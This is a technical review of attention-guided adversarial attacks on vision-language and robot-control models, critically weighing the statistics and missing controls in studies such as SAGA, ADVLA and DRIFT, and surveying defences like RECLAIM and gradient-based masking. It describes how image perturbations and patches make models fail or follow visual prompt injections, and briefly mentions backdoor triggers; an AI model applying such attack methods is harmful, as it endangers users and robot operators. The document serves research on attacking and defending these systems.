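Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* that random crops waste updates on regions with little influence. Their Stage-wise Attention-Guided Attack (SAGA) is a different method from the Self-Attention Gradient Attack, which has the same acronym.

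The attack takes its attention map from one open vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, so the attacker needs no access to the target's attention. Qwen3-VL-8B first describes the clean image, and the map records the attention from the words of the description to each part of the image. Patch-Fool instead uses the attention between image patches inside a ViT. After building the map, the attack changes one region at a time, starting with small areas of high attention and moving on to larger ones. Separate surrogate models supply the gradients, and no pixel value may change by more than 16/255.

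Kwak and colleagues first checked whether attention predicts sensitivity. They paired each of 10 images with 5 target texts. For each pair, they applied a single gradient step to each of 20 random regions and measured how much the loss changed. Across the 1,000 trials, the correlation between a region's attention and the change in loss was positive in most layers of the three open models they tested. The trials were far from independent, however, because they used only 10 images. The correlation could also arise because attention and sensitivity are both high near the centre of the image for other reasons.

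For a single small step, gradients are the best guide to which patches to perturb, and the attacker can compute them directly on the surrogate models. Attention is worth using only if it predicts something beyond this first step. Kwak and colleagues did not include gradient-ranked regions in their comparison.

### High, random and low attention

The main test keeps the staged schedule and changes only how the attack picks regions. The table gives success rates in per cent, with M-Attack's rates from the same study for comparison.

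| Target | High attention | Random | Low attention | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49 | 47.2 | 46.2 | 36 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 47 | 45 | 43 | 42 |

High-attention regions did best on both targets, but the differences are small. Kwak and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of images and target texts in their main comparison but don't say how many they used in this test. If they also used 1,000 here, and the samples were independent, the standard error of each difference would be about 2.2 points. The lead over random regions would then be 0.8 standard errors on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.9 on Qwen3.8 27B, and the lead over low-attention regions would be 1.3 and 1.8, respectively.

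A paired test could be more sensitive, because all the rules presumably attacked the same images. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the high-attention attack succeeded on 18 more of the 1,000 images than the random attack. This difference would be significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test only if the two attacks had different outcomes on at most 84 images, which would be very close agreement for attacks that change different parts of the picture. An unpaired experiment would need about 12,000 images per rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.8 percentage points.

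The selection methods ranked in the same order on both target models, which mildly supports using attention. The evidence would be stronger if the targets had been tested on different images, because an attacked image that works on one model is more likely to work on the other.

The standard errors don't include the uncertainty that comes from how these studies measure success. A language model judges each attack by rating how closely the target model's description of the image matches the target text. The staged attack succeeded on 49% of images against Gemini 2.5 Flash with the default judge, but on 26% and 36% with two other judges. It beat M-Attack under every judge, so large differences between attacks seem dependable, but a two-point gap might disappear with a different judge.

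Repeated measurements can also differ. Zhao and colleagues report 58%, 72% and 76% in different experiments for what appears to be the same attack on GPT-6 Luna, using 100 image pairs. They queried the model with its default random sampling, which may explain some of the variation.

Most of the staged attack's improvement over M-Attack did not depend on attention. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the staged schedule with random regions beat M-Attack by 11.2 points, and choosing high-attention regions added 1.8. On Qwen3.8 27B, the gains were 3 and 2 points. The staged attack had the highest success rate on all 14 models in the main comparison, by 1 to 14 points, but those results combine the effects of the schedule and the attention map. The objective may also contribute, since the original M-Attack matches a target picture and the staged attack matches a target text.

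Attention may also be more useful than this test shows. The staged attack expands its regions as it proceeds, until they include every patch. Large regions overlap whichever rule picks them, so the three rules probably differ most in the early stages. A test that confined the whole attack to, say, a tenth of the image would show their differences more clearly.

### The order of the regions

Kwak and colleagues also varied only the order of the high-attention regions, keeping the regions themselves and the number of updates fixed. The reverse order starts with the last region on the list, the random order shuffles the list, and the cyclic order moves to the next region after every update, going back to the start after the last one. The table shows success rates in per cent and again includes M-Attack from the main comparison.

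| Schedule | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-VL-235B | GPT-5 mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed order | 49 | 44 | 63 | 41 | 49 |
| Cyclic | 49 | 37 | 51 | 36 | 43 |
| Random order | 47 | 35 | 48 | 32 | 41 |
| Reverse | 49 | 32 | 46 | 33 | 40 |
| M-Attack | 36 | 41 | 57 | 35 | 42 |

Order had a much clearer effect than selection on some targets. On Qwen3-VL-235B, the proposed order beat the best alternative by 12 points, which is more than 5 standard errors if each result comes from 1,000 images. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it performed the same as the reverse and cyclic orders.

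The attack also needed to use the high-attention regions in the right order. With the three alternative orders, it averaged 40% to 43%, about the same as M-Attack with its random crops. All three alternatives did worse than M-Attack on Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-VL-235B. With the right order, the complete attack beat M-Attack on those two models by 3 and 6 points.

The benefit of the proposed order may have little to do with attention, because the sequence runs from small regions to large ones as well as from high to lower attention. An attack that ends with small regions may upset changes it made earlier across the whole image, while one that ends with large regions can readjust everything together. Kwak and colleagues attribute the benefit to moving towards larger regions without restarting from smaller ones. To isolate the effect of attention, they would need to test random regions from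 small to large on Qwen3-VL-235B. They tested random regions on the staged schedule only against Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B, where the random choice came within two points of the attention-based one.

### Where the attention goes

Kwak and colleagues justify the order with a formula for what happens when a region loses attention. Let $m_H$ be the share of attention on the attacked region, the hotspot, before the attack and $m_H'$ its share afterwards. Another region R, which starts with a share of $m_R$, is predicted to gain

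$$m_R'-m_R=m_R\,\frac{m_H-m_H'}{1-m_H}$$

Suppose the hotspot's share falls from 0.40 to 0.25. The share of the rest of the image rises from 0.60 to 0.75, so each region there sees its share grow by a quarter. A region with a share of 0.10 gains 0.025, and one with 0.02 gains 0.005.

The formula follows from the softmax. Each weight is the exponential of a score, divided by the sum of all the exponentials. If the attack changes only the scores inside the hotspot, the sum changes but the other exponentials do not, so all the other weights change by the same factor. The result depends on the scores outside the hotspot staying fixed, but a perturbation in one region can alter tokens elsewhere through earlier layers, and Kwak and colleagues measured changes in those outside scores.

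Their measurements fit the formula only roughly. They attacked the 10% of patches with the most attention on 1,000 images and recorded the average attention per patch. These averages imply that the hotspot's share of attention fell from about 39% to 20%. The formula predicts that such a fall would raise attention in every other region by 32%, but it rose by 43% in the next 10% of patches and by 27% in the remaining 80%. The larger gain in the next most attended patches favours the proposed sequence, but the uneven gains also show that scores outside the hotspot had changed.

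The correlation between a region's attention before the attack and the attention it gained was 0.409, which accounts for about 17% of the variation in the gains. Starting attention therefore predicts the direction of the shift much better than its size for a particular region. When the attack changed a random region instead, the correlation was about zero, although the original hotspot still lost attention.

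The staged attack lowers attention to the region it perturbs, whereas the optimised patches in Attention-Fool and the robot-control attack in *DRIFT* drew more attention. These results need not conflict, because the patch attacks could rewrite a small area completely, while the staged attack makes limited changes to the most attended part of a picture to suggest different content. Attention to the main object also fell when Gu and colleagues damaged it with noise and blur.

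The formula describes where attention goes but doesn't identify where the next change would do the most damage. It also adds no information about which region to attack second, because if attention to all the other regions grows by the same factor, their order stays the same as in the original map.

### Recomputing the map

A new map should help the attacker little if the order of the remaining regions hardly changes. Kwak and colleagues tested this by redrawing the regions at each stage, using the current attacked image and a new description of it. Average success over nine targets was 48% with recomputed maps and 47% with the fixed one. Recomputing did better on four targets, worse on three and equally well on two. Its largest gain was 4 points, on Llama 4 Maverick. That is about 1.8 standard errors, which is not surprising for the largest of nine differences.

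The time per image rose about fourfold, from 81 to 324 seconds. For an attacker with that much time, a fixed map seems better unless recomputing it helps against a particular target far more than it did on average.

The small difference is consistent with the redistribution formula but does not confirm it. The difference would also be small if the exact regions mattered little, as the comparison with random regions suggests.

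### Which model supplies the map

The source of the map made little difference. Against Qwen3-VL-235B, the attack succeeded on 63% of images with a map from Qwen3-VL-8B, 63% with one from LLaVA-13B and 61% with one from LLaVA-7B. Against LLaVA-1.5-7B, the success rates with those maps were 67%, 71% and 69%, respectively. A map from the target's own model family was not consistently better, and averaging the three maps did not beat using Qwen3-VL-8B alone.

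This result is more encouraging for borrowed attention than Wei and colleagues' explanation for ATA's failure or the tests in *Latent Danger Zone*, where guidance from another type of model sometimes reduced success. Borrowed attention may help because vision-language models that describe an image agree about its main objects, even if the ViTs inside them process it differently. Alternatively, any reasonable set of regions may work about as well as those attention selects.

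The choice of layer seems to matter more than the choice of model. Kwak and colleagues used layer 29 of Qwen3-VL-8B because its attention correlated most with sensitivity. Layer 17, which also correlated highly, gave nearly the same success rates. With layer 4, which correlated less, success fell from 63% to 58% on Qwen3-VL-235B and from 41% to 36% on GPT-5 mini. Each drop is about 2.3 standard errors for samples of 1,000.

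Patch-Fool had shown a similar dependence on the layer, with the poor layers doing worse than random choice. Kwak and colleagues did not test random regions on these two targets, so the drop could mean that the regions chosen using layer 29 are unusually good or that those chosen using layer 4 are, as in Patch-Fool, worse than random.

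## Robot-control models: what attention masks do and do not show

Researchers have also used attention-guided attacks against models that control robots. In simulation, an attack that updated only the tenth of each image receiving the most attention did as much damage as one that updated the whole image. This result supports concentrating a perturbation on a few patches, but the study did not test whether random or gradient-ranked patches would have worked as well. A later attack outperformed random placement on ten tasks, and another succeeded at a location that had received little attention.

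A vision-language-action (VLA) model converts camera images and a written instruction into tokens and combines them in a transformer. It computes the robot's next movements from the result, and repeats the process as new images arrive.

### Updating a tenth of the patches

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *ADVLA*, attacked OpenVLA, an open model that processes each image with two ViTs and passes their combined features to a language model. Their attacker can compute gradients through the ViTs but has no access to the language model or the component that produces actions. The attack therefore can't aim for a wrong movement directly. It changes the pixels so that the image features F differ as much as possible from the clean features F₀, by increasing the loss

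$$\mathcal{L}=1-\frac{F\cdot F_0}{\lVert F\rVert\,\lVert F_0\rVert}$$

The attack starts over on every camera frame. Three versions use an attention map from one of the two ViTs, which divides the image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches. Top-k masking updates only the pixels in the highest-ranked tenth of the patches, about 25 of 256. Attention weighting multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the attention at that pixel. Top-k loss can change any pixel but measures the difference in features only at the highest-ranked patches.

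The tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten manipulation tasks, and 50 attempts at each task. The table shows the average failure rate in per cent, so higher figures mean stronger attacks. The attack took two steps at the 2/255 limit and four at 4/255.

| Perturbation | Limit of 2/255 | Limit of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.50 | 23.50 |
| Random noise | 24.25 | 25.15 |
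| Whole image | 39.15 | 90.70 |
| Top-k masking | 39.10 | 91.38 |
| Attention weighting | 47.35 | 92.40 |
| Top-k loss | 38.15 | 87.53 |

Masking made no measurable difference. With 2,000 attempts per attack, the gap at 2/255 amounts to a single attempt, and the gap of 0.68 points at 4/255 is about 0.8 standard errors. (Some published rates, such as 98.5% of 500 attempts, do not correspond to whole numbers, so the true counts may differ slightly.)

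It is surprising that perturbing the other 90% of the image added nothing, because an attack on the whole image can make every change the masked attack can, and more. One possible reason is that the loss weights every feature equally, while the robot's movements depend on only some of them. Changing an empty part of the table might raise the loss without making the robot fail. If so, the masked attack left out only changes that did not contribute to failure.

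But attention may not have been responsible for finding the useful part. About 25 patches scattered at random would also reach many areas of the image, and self-attention would spread their effect to the other tokens. In the Patch-Fool experiment, a single random patch did nearly as much damage as the most attended one, although the attacker there could change the whole patch.

The top-k loss gives a reason for doubt. It used attention to choose which features to disrupt, and at 4/255 it did 3.2 points worse than the plain attack, or about 3.2 standard errors.

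Zhang and colleagues report in their summary a success rate of nearly 100% while modifying fewer than 10% of the patches. That figure comes from six steps at 4/255, where the plain attack and top-k masking both caused failure every time. With five steps, the two attacks had identical failure rates on all four sets of tasks, averaging 99.6%, although the published average for the plain attack is 99.75%. One selection rule could therefore outperform another only at weaker settings.

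### Two problems in the printed algorithm

Attention weighting had the highest failure rate at both limits, but according to the printed algorithm it should have had no effect. The algorithm multiplies the gradient by the attention map and then keeps only the sign, which positive weights cannot change. The Self-Attention Gradient Attack has the same problem when used against a single ViT.

The 8.2-point gain at 2/255 is more than five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Negative weights would not explain it. Bicubic interpolation, used to enlarge the attention map, can produce slightly negative weights beside a sharp peak, but these would push pixels the wrong way and weaken the attack. Rounding probably does not explain the gain either. Very small products might round to zero and leave some pixels unchanged, but top-k masking left most pixels unchanged and gained nothing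 at this limit. The code may apply the weights differently from the printed version.

Attention weights can change the result if they enter the loss instead, as in *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), where they give highly attended features more influence on the objective. Suppose one pixel affects two features, which contribute 0.3 and −0.2 to its gradient. The sum is 0.1, but doubling the weight of the second feature makes it −0.1, so the pixel moves in the opposite direction. If ADVLA's code did something similar, its gain could be real, but that gain would show the value of weighting the objective, not of choosing patches.

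The second problem concerns the starting noise. The algorithm adds random noise to the whole image before the first step, and the mask applies only to the later updates. As printed, the attack therefore modifies every patch and optimises a tenth of them. A published example shows noise only on the selected patches, so the code may remove it elsewhere. (The description also gives the noise as Gaussian in the text and uniform in the algorithm.)

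The attack needs some starting noise. On the clean image, F equals F₀, so the loss is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero, which would leave the first step with no direction. Adding noise only to the selected patches would solve this just as well and would keep the perturbation sparse.

Leftover noise is unlikely to explain the results by itself, since random noise at 4/255 raised the failure rate by only 1.65 points. The leftover noise could still strengthen the optimised patches, and the published comparisons do not rule that out.

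The printed equations also seem to apply the 4/255 pixel limit to each step instead of the total change. Each step moves a pixel by only 1/255, so the limit would never take effect, and after six steps a pixel could have moved by 6/255 plus the starting noise. This may be another error in the description, but it makes the size of the perturbations harder to determine.

### The missing controls

To show that attention selects good patches, the experiment would also need to test masks of the same size chosen in other ways, most importantly at random. The attack runs separately on each frame, so a random mask could either stay fixed throughout an attempt or be redrawn for every frame. A fixed mask might miss the robot and the objects entirely, while redrawn masks would sometimes include them. Testing both would show how much of any advantage comes from following the robot as it moves.

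The gradient of this loss is zero everywhere on the clean image, so it can't rank the patches there. To build a gradient-ranked mask, the attacker would have to add a little noise to the image first and average each patch's gradient saliency, preferably over several noise samples. At perturbation limits as small as 2/255, the theoretical argument for ranking by gradients is strong, but it applies to the loss being optimised, which here is only a proxy for the robot's failure.

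The third useful control is a mask that covers the robot arm, because Zhang and colleagues observe that the ViTs' attention always falls mainly there. If this mask worked as well as one based on attention, the attention scores would add nothing beyond the arm's location.

These tests would need little computation. Zhang and colleagues report about 0.06 seconds per step, so two steps on each frame take 0.12 seconds. If attempts average at most 330 frames, 2,000 of them would need at most 22 hours of attack computation per mask. At the 2/255 limit, this number of attempts would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4.3 points.

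### Important regions and the attention that finds them

Attention in VLA models tends to fall on the parts of the image that matter for the task. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured the attention to image patches from action tokens, which the model uses to produce movements. On LIBERO's long tasks, the patch with the most attention lay on the robot or a task object 96% of the time in OpenVLA and 63% of the time in π0.5, a newer VLA model.

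They then hid parts of the scene by replacing them with background. Hiding the robot lowered OpenVLA's success rate by an average of 69 points, and hiding the target object lowered it by 48. For π0.5, hiding the target object lowered the success rate the most, by 76 points.

These results support the idea that attention finds important regions. But, as with blanked patches, the harm from hiding a region is a poor measure of the harm from altering it slightly. The model might reliably recognise a large, distinctive robot arm under noise, while the same noise in a less important region changes its output substantially.

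The source of the attention also matters. Shi and colleagues blocked attention along particular routes and counted how many tasks the robot still completed. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, across LIBERO's four sets of tasks.

| Blocked route | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 96.9 |
| From action tokens to the image | 23.4 | 1.0 |
| Between the image and the instruction | 0.0 | 40.0 |

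OpenVLA kept some of its ability when the action tokens could not attend to the image, because information from the image had already reached the instruction tokens. Blocking the exchange between image and instruction tokens left it unable to complete any task. π0.5 depended much more than OpenVLA on the direct route from the image to the actions.

An attention map from one route may therefore miss information that travels by another. Attention from the instruction looks like a sensible guide for OpenVLA, while attention from the action tokens looks better for π0.5. ADVLA used neither, because it took its map from inside one of OpenVLA's two ViTs, before the image reached the language model. Zhang and colleagues do not say which one.

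### Choosing a location from the first frames

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses attention from the instruction to place an adversarial patch. The attacker sees only the first 10 to 40 camera frames of a task and must then fix the patch's location and content for the rest of the attempt.

The method takes the last of these frames and gives each image patch the highest attention it receives from any word in the instruction. It then places the adversarial patch over the 3 by 3 block of patches with the highest total. If $A_{z,ij}$ is the attention from word z to the patch in row i and column j, summed over heads, the score of a block W is

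$$T(W)=\sum_{(i,j)\in W}\;\max_{z}A_{z,ij}$$

Taking the maximum over words gives a patch a high score if even one word attends to it strongly. But this also means a single uninformative word can decide the location. If a word such as "the" attends mostly to a background patch, that patch scores as highly as an object the instruction names.

Unlike ADVLA, this study compares placing the patch by attention with placing it at random. Wang and colleagues tested both on ten simulated tasks, keeping all other settings the same. They report that placing the patch by attention consistently raised the attack success rate. The results appear in a chart, and the text doesn't state the size of the gain or its uncertainty. All ten tasks come from a single one of LIBERO's four task sets.

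Random placement is also a weak baseline in a robot scene. Much of the image may be bare table or wall, and a small patch there can miss everything relevant, just as random patches often missed the traffic signs in *Seeing Isn't Believing*. Placing the patch on the target object or the gripper might work as well as following attention scores. Wang and colleagues leave comparisons with stronger placement rules to future work, so their test supports using attention rather than random placement but doesn't establish that attention is better than other informed choices.

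A second comparison varied which frames supplied the attention. With K = 30, attention from the last frame gave an average success rate of 81.0%, and attention averaged over all 30 frames gave 77.7%. With K = 10, the rates were 58.7% and 58.0%. The 3.3-point gap at K = 30 is about 3.6 standard errors if the 4,000 attempts were independent, but attempts at the same task probably resemble each other.

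The last frame may work better because it shows where the robot and objects are when the patch first appears. But the scene keeps changing, and the longest tasks can last 520 frames. Shi and colleagues found that attention moved from the first object to the second as a robot did a two-part task. A location chosen from the opening frames could therefore lose its advantage partway through. Testing placement at several later points would show how quickly this happens.

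The attack success rates that Wang and colleagues report probably exclude attempts that would have failed anyway, so they cannot be compared with ADVLA's failure rates. Wang and colleagues define the rates as the share of attempts that fail under attack. Yet one of the rival methods in their comparison reached only 12.0% on the long tasks, while OpenVLA fails at 46.3% of such tasks without any attack, according to Zhang and colleagues.

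### A successful attack at a low-attention location

DRIFT, the attack by Tae and Lee, placed its patch at a fixed location over the robot's gripper in the wrist camera's view. In simulation, it caused failure in 99.8% of the tasks that π0, the predecessor of π0.5, could otherwise complete. An unoptimised random patch in the same place caused failure in 3.7%, so covering that part of the view alone did little harm.

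With the patch in place, this location's share of attention from the word "bowl" rose from 1.7% to about 30%. Under the softmax, the low starting share made this rise only slightly harder, requiring the attention score to increase by roughly 3.2, compared with 2.5 if the location had started at 3.5%, its share under evenly spread attention. A ranking by attention from "bowl" would have passed over this location, even though the attack there left almost no room for improvement.

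Low attention from the word "bowl" to the gripper is unsurprising, but attention from another word or the action tokens might be higher, so a different attention map might have favoured the gripper. Shi and colleagues found that hiding the gripper substantially reduced π0.5's success, which suggests that the location was relevant to the robot's movements. The measurements cover only one task and one word, and Tae and Lee did not test other locations. The measurements are evidence against the idea that a patch must start with high attention, but they do not show whether a high-attention location would have needed a smaller patch or fewer optimisation steps.

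Other attacks also draw high attention to a patch without using attention to choose its position. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), optimised patches drew OpenVLA's attention, while random patches left it largely stable. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), Lu, Yu and colleagues train a patch at random positions to attract attention wherever it appears. An attention map recorded during such an attack shows where the patch is, which may not be where attention was highest before the patch was added.

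### Changing the position of the patch

Two simulated experiments varied the patch's position directly, although neither used attention to choose it. Both attacked world action models, which learn to predict how a scene will change as well as how the robot should move. *TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a patch in each corner of one camera view, with 2,000 attempts per condition. The table shows the robot's success rate in per cent, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

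| Patch | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 81.45 | 97.55 | 96.20 | 93.80 |
| Optimised for that corner | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Optimised for the upper left | 0.00 | 93.50 | 94.85 | 95.00 |

Covering the upper left corner with a random patch lowered success by about 16 points from the clean rate of 97.65%, which suggests that this corner is the most sensitive. The difference between corners disappeared when the attacker optimised the patch content for each one. However, a patch optimised for one corner was almost harmless in the others. Gu and colleagues found the same dependence on position when they moved optimised patches on DeiT.

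The patch covered about 6.5% of the input, and the robot failed every time whichever corner the patch was in, so the test could not rank the corners. Testing a smaller patch could have ranked them. With a patch covering 3.35% of the input in the upper left, the robot still succeeded 65.6% of the time, but Lu and colleagues did not try that size elsewhere.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, kept the patch's content fixed and compared a position near a task object with three set positions on the table. Across five robot models, the robots' task success rates were 24% to 50% with the patch near the object and 50% to 91% with it at the other positions. However, they had optimised the patches for positions near objects, which may explain part of the attack's advantage there, as in the experiments by Fendley and colleagues. Optimising new content for each of the other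 positions would show how much of the difference remains.

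## Finding the perturbed region afterwards: attention and gradients in defences

A defender has to find the region an attacker has altered, or at least limit its effect. An optimised patch often draws a lot of attention, so many defences suppress or smooth unusually high attention scores. The results of these defences are further evidence about what attention scores indicate, although defenders measure the scores after the attack, not before it as an attacker does when choosing patches.

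### Smoothing attention

Gu and colleagues proposed an early defence of this kind in 2021. They divide the attention scores Z by a temperature T greater than 1 before applying the softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(Z_{ij}/T)}{\sum_k \exp(Z_{ik}/T)}$$

Dividing the attention scores by a temperature T greater than 1 shrinks the gaps between them. Suppose a patch scores 9.9 higher than each of the other 196 tokens, which gives it 99% of the attention. With T = 2, the gap becomes 4.95 and the patch's share falls to 42%.

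Smoothing doesn't require the defender to know where the patch is. Gu and colleagues report that it made ViTs more robust at several temperatures and rarely reduced accuracy on clean images, but they show the results only in a chart. It barely helped Swin transformers, probably because of their local windows. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can aim for a larger gap, so the defence makes capturing attention harder but not impossible.

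### Statistically unusual tokens

The case for *STRAP-ViT* (2026) also starts from patches that capture attention, but the defence itself never uses attention scores. It looks for tokens with unusual contents before the first attention layer. A softmax turns the values of the token at position t into a probability distribution p, and the defence compares this with q, the average distribution at that position in clean images. With H as the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, the score is

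$$s_t=\sqrt{H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right)-\tfrac12H(p)-\tfrac12H(q)}$$

The score is zero when the distributions match. The defence then applies a random combination of transformations to the highest-scoring tokens, usually two to eight of the 196, to destroy the adversarial pattern.

On ImageNet, a 40-pixel version of Brown's patch reduced the accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 80.5% to 3.6%, and the defence restored it to 78.8%. On clean images, the defence lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on ImageNet and 1.8 points on Caltech-101, a smaller photo collection. Patches designed to look statistically normal and survive the transformations lowered accuracy by up to 15 points.

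Some of the published figures can't be right. One accuracy is 100.3%, and the results for an attack with two, three and four patches are identical to those for a different, single-patch attack. The defence is meant to cover at least half of the adversarial area, but in the two-patch test it transformed four tokens, which cover at most 1,024 pixels, less than a third of the area of two 40×40-pixel patches.

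### Attention and trial edits on a robot

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to defend robot-control models without retraining them. It looks for patches of the camera image that receive high attention from frame to frame. It discounts the robot's arm and gripper because they attract attention for good reasons, and it calculates their position from the joint angles. This produces up to five suspicious regions.

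The defence then tries several edits on each region, such as greying it out, blurring it or filling it in from its surroundings. It favours edits that reduce attention to the region and increase the model's confidence in its next movement. It normally keeps the chosen edit for 20 control steps before searching again.

Zhu and colleagues tested the defence on OpenVLA in simulation, with 50-pixel patches placed on the background. The table shows the robot's task success rate in per cent. The shuffled patch contains the pixels of the optimised patch in random order.

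| Input | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.75 | 67.50 |
| Plain grey patch | 67.92 | 59.17 |
| Shuffled patch | 69.58 | 61.25 |
| Optimised patch | 0.00 | 52.92 |

On clean images, the defence lowered success only slightly on average, but on long tasks the robot succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts with the defence and 10 of 20 without it. The drop on long tasks was clearer with either of the two harmless patches in view, at 25 points, based on 60 attempts per condition. On a second robot model, NORA, the defence raised success under attack only from 37.1% to 40.1%, which is within chance variation.

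Zhu and colleagues' defence needed its trial edits to tell the patch from the other regions that attention flagged. When they skipped these edits and greyed out every flagged region, success under attack fell from 52.9% to 7.1%, and the overlap between the edited area and the patch (their shared area divided by their combined area) fell from 50.8% to 14.9%. Attention may still have flagged the patch, because if one of five equally large regions matched it exactly, the overlap would be only 20%.

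### Locating the region by gradients

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, use gradients to defend vision-language models against visual prompt injection, in which an altered image makes the model produce text chosen by the attacker. They first zeroed a short run of image tokens at different positions across the image. On Qwen2-VL, the attack still worked when they zeroed tokens at most positions, but failed at a few narrow ones. The attack therefore depended on a small part of the image, even though the attacker had perturbed all of it.

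To find that part, they use h, the model's last internal vector before it produces the first word. The score of image token e_j measures how strongly the token affects the length of that vector:

$$s_j=\left\lVert\nabla_{e_j}\lVert h\rVert_2\right\rVert_2$$

The defence sets the top 5% of image tokens to zero. This took one extra forward and backward pass and raised the average response time from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds.

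A simpler score would use the gradient of the first word's probability. But when the model gives that word a probability near 1, the gradient is close to zero and carries little information about the later words. An attack that keeps the normal first word and changes the rest could therefore go undetected. Zhang and colleagues prove that their score ranks tokens in nearly the same order as the gradient of the full attack loss. However, they assume that the loss gradient for the remaining words points along h, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

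The experiments give better support. One attack that controls the start of the answer made Qwen2-VL comply with 97.7% of harmful requests. Masking tokens by the first-word gradient reduced this to 31.5%, and masking by the new score reduced it to 20.2%. Across five kinds of prompt injection on the same model, the defence lowered the average attack success rate from 90.5% to zero.

The defence lowered the score on MM-Vet, a general test of vision-language models, from 62.3 to 56.8. Zhang and colleagues report this drop in their appendix, but describe virtually no loss of ability in the main text. The defence was also weaker against attackers who included the masking in their optimisation. Their success rate rose from 0.9% to 19.1% at one pixel limit and from zero to 31.8% at a limit twice as large.

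*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) uses gradients in a defence for robots. The defence calculates where the arm should appear from the joint sensors and the camera's known position, then compares this with where the model's image features suggest the arm is. A large discrepancy, D, is treated as a sign of an attack. To locate the patch, the defence computes the gradient of D with respect to every pixel and averages it over 16 noisy copies of the image. It then blocks attention to the highest-ranked tokens outside the expected robot area, one at a time, recomputing D after each. It stops when D no longer exceeds the detection threshold or it has blocked a preset maximum number of tokens.

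In simulation, one optimised patch reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero on all four sets of tasks, and the defence restored it to an average of 64%. The average on clean images was 68% with or without the defence. On a real robot arm, the defence raised success under attack from 5 of 20 attempts to 16. These results can't be compared directly with those of Zhu and colleagues, because the patches and placements differed.

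### Which score finds the patch?

After attacking DeiT-S, Gu and colleagues checked whether the pixel with the largest gradient in the whole image lay inside the altered grid patch. It did in 8.3% of cases using the gradient for the true class and 9.6% using the gradient for the wrong class the model had predicted. A random pixel would fall there 0.5% of the time, so the gradient carries some information, but a defender who removed the patch with the largest gradient would usually remove the wrong one. On ResNet-50, the figures were only 0.17% and 0.25%.

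Averaging the gradient over each patch or over several noisy copies of the image might work better. Gu and colleagues also computed attention rollout for attacked images but published the results only as pictures, so their study doesn't show whether attention rollout or the gradient finds the perturbed patch more often.

Wang and colleagues come closest to a comparison, testing their detector against ARMOR, a defence that looks for abnormal attention. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores an attacked frame higher than a clean one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. For seven patch attacks on OpenVLA, ARMOR averaged between 0.83 and 0.96, while their detector averaged at least 0.99. On π0, ARMOR scored 0.92, 0.51 and 0.44 on three attacks, and their detector scored at least 0.98 on all three.

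This test measures whether a detector notices an attack, not whether it finds the altered region. The new detector also gets independent information from the joint sensors, and it uses gradients only after flagging an attack. Wang and colleagues show the gradient-based locations only in example images. None of these studies directly compares attention and gradients at finding the altered region. A simple test would rank the 196 patches of each attacked image once by attention and once by gradients, then count how often each ranking put the altered patch first.

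### High attention in the wrong place

*Adversarial Decoys* (Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and Buttazzo, 2026) found that the highest attention scores can lie outside the region that causes the error. In its ImageNet experiments on several ViTs, the attack kept much of its effect when this happened. A defence that removes the most attended tokens may therefore remove harmless ones and leave those that cause the error.

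Some attacks also leave no single region to find. Jayasundara and colleagues' whole-image attack disrupts a detector's attention without using a patch or concentrating attention on one token. *DetectViT* (2026) shows a similar limit for backdoors, which make a model misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appears in the image. Checking whether all attention heads focus on the same place detected three patch-shaped triggers almost perfectly but failed completely on a trigger blended into the image. Attention can still help detect a trigger when its peak doesn't show the location. A measure of how much the concentration of attention varies between heads detected 96% of the blended triggers, with 3% false alarms.

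### Does concentrated attention make a model easier to attack?

Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025), in *PatchGuard*, argue that a ViT is more vulnerable when each token attends to only a few others. They study models that find defects in manufactured goods and abnormal areas in medical scans. Their argument considers one attention layer, with the tokens as the columns of X and each token's attention weights as a column of S. If the attention weights stay fixed, changing the layer's output by R requires a change to the input tokens of roughly

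$$\delta=W_V^{+}\,R\,S^{+}$$

where + marks a pseudo-inverse, which undoes a matrix as far as possible. Nafez and colleagues use the largest eigenvalue of S⁺ to bound the size of δ. When every token attends only to itself, this eigenvalue is 1. They argue that it is larger when attention is more spread out, so the attacker needs a larger perturbation.

The argument is suggestive but doesn't prove the claim. The bound is an upper limit, so a higher value allows a larger perturbation but doesn't require one. The eigenvalue also doesn't rise steadily as attention spreads. With two tokens that each give 90% of their attention to themselves and 10% to the other, it is 1.25. With a 60–40 split it is 5, but with an even split it falls to 1. Also, nearly every token in a patch attack attends to the same token, which differs from the case where each token attends only to itself.

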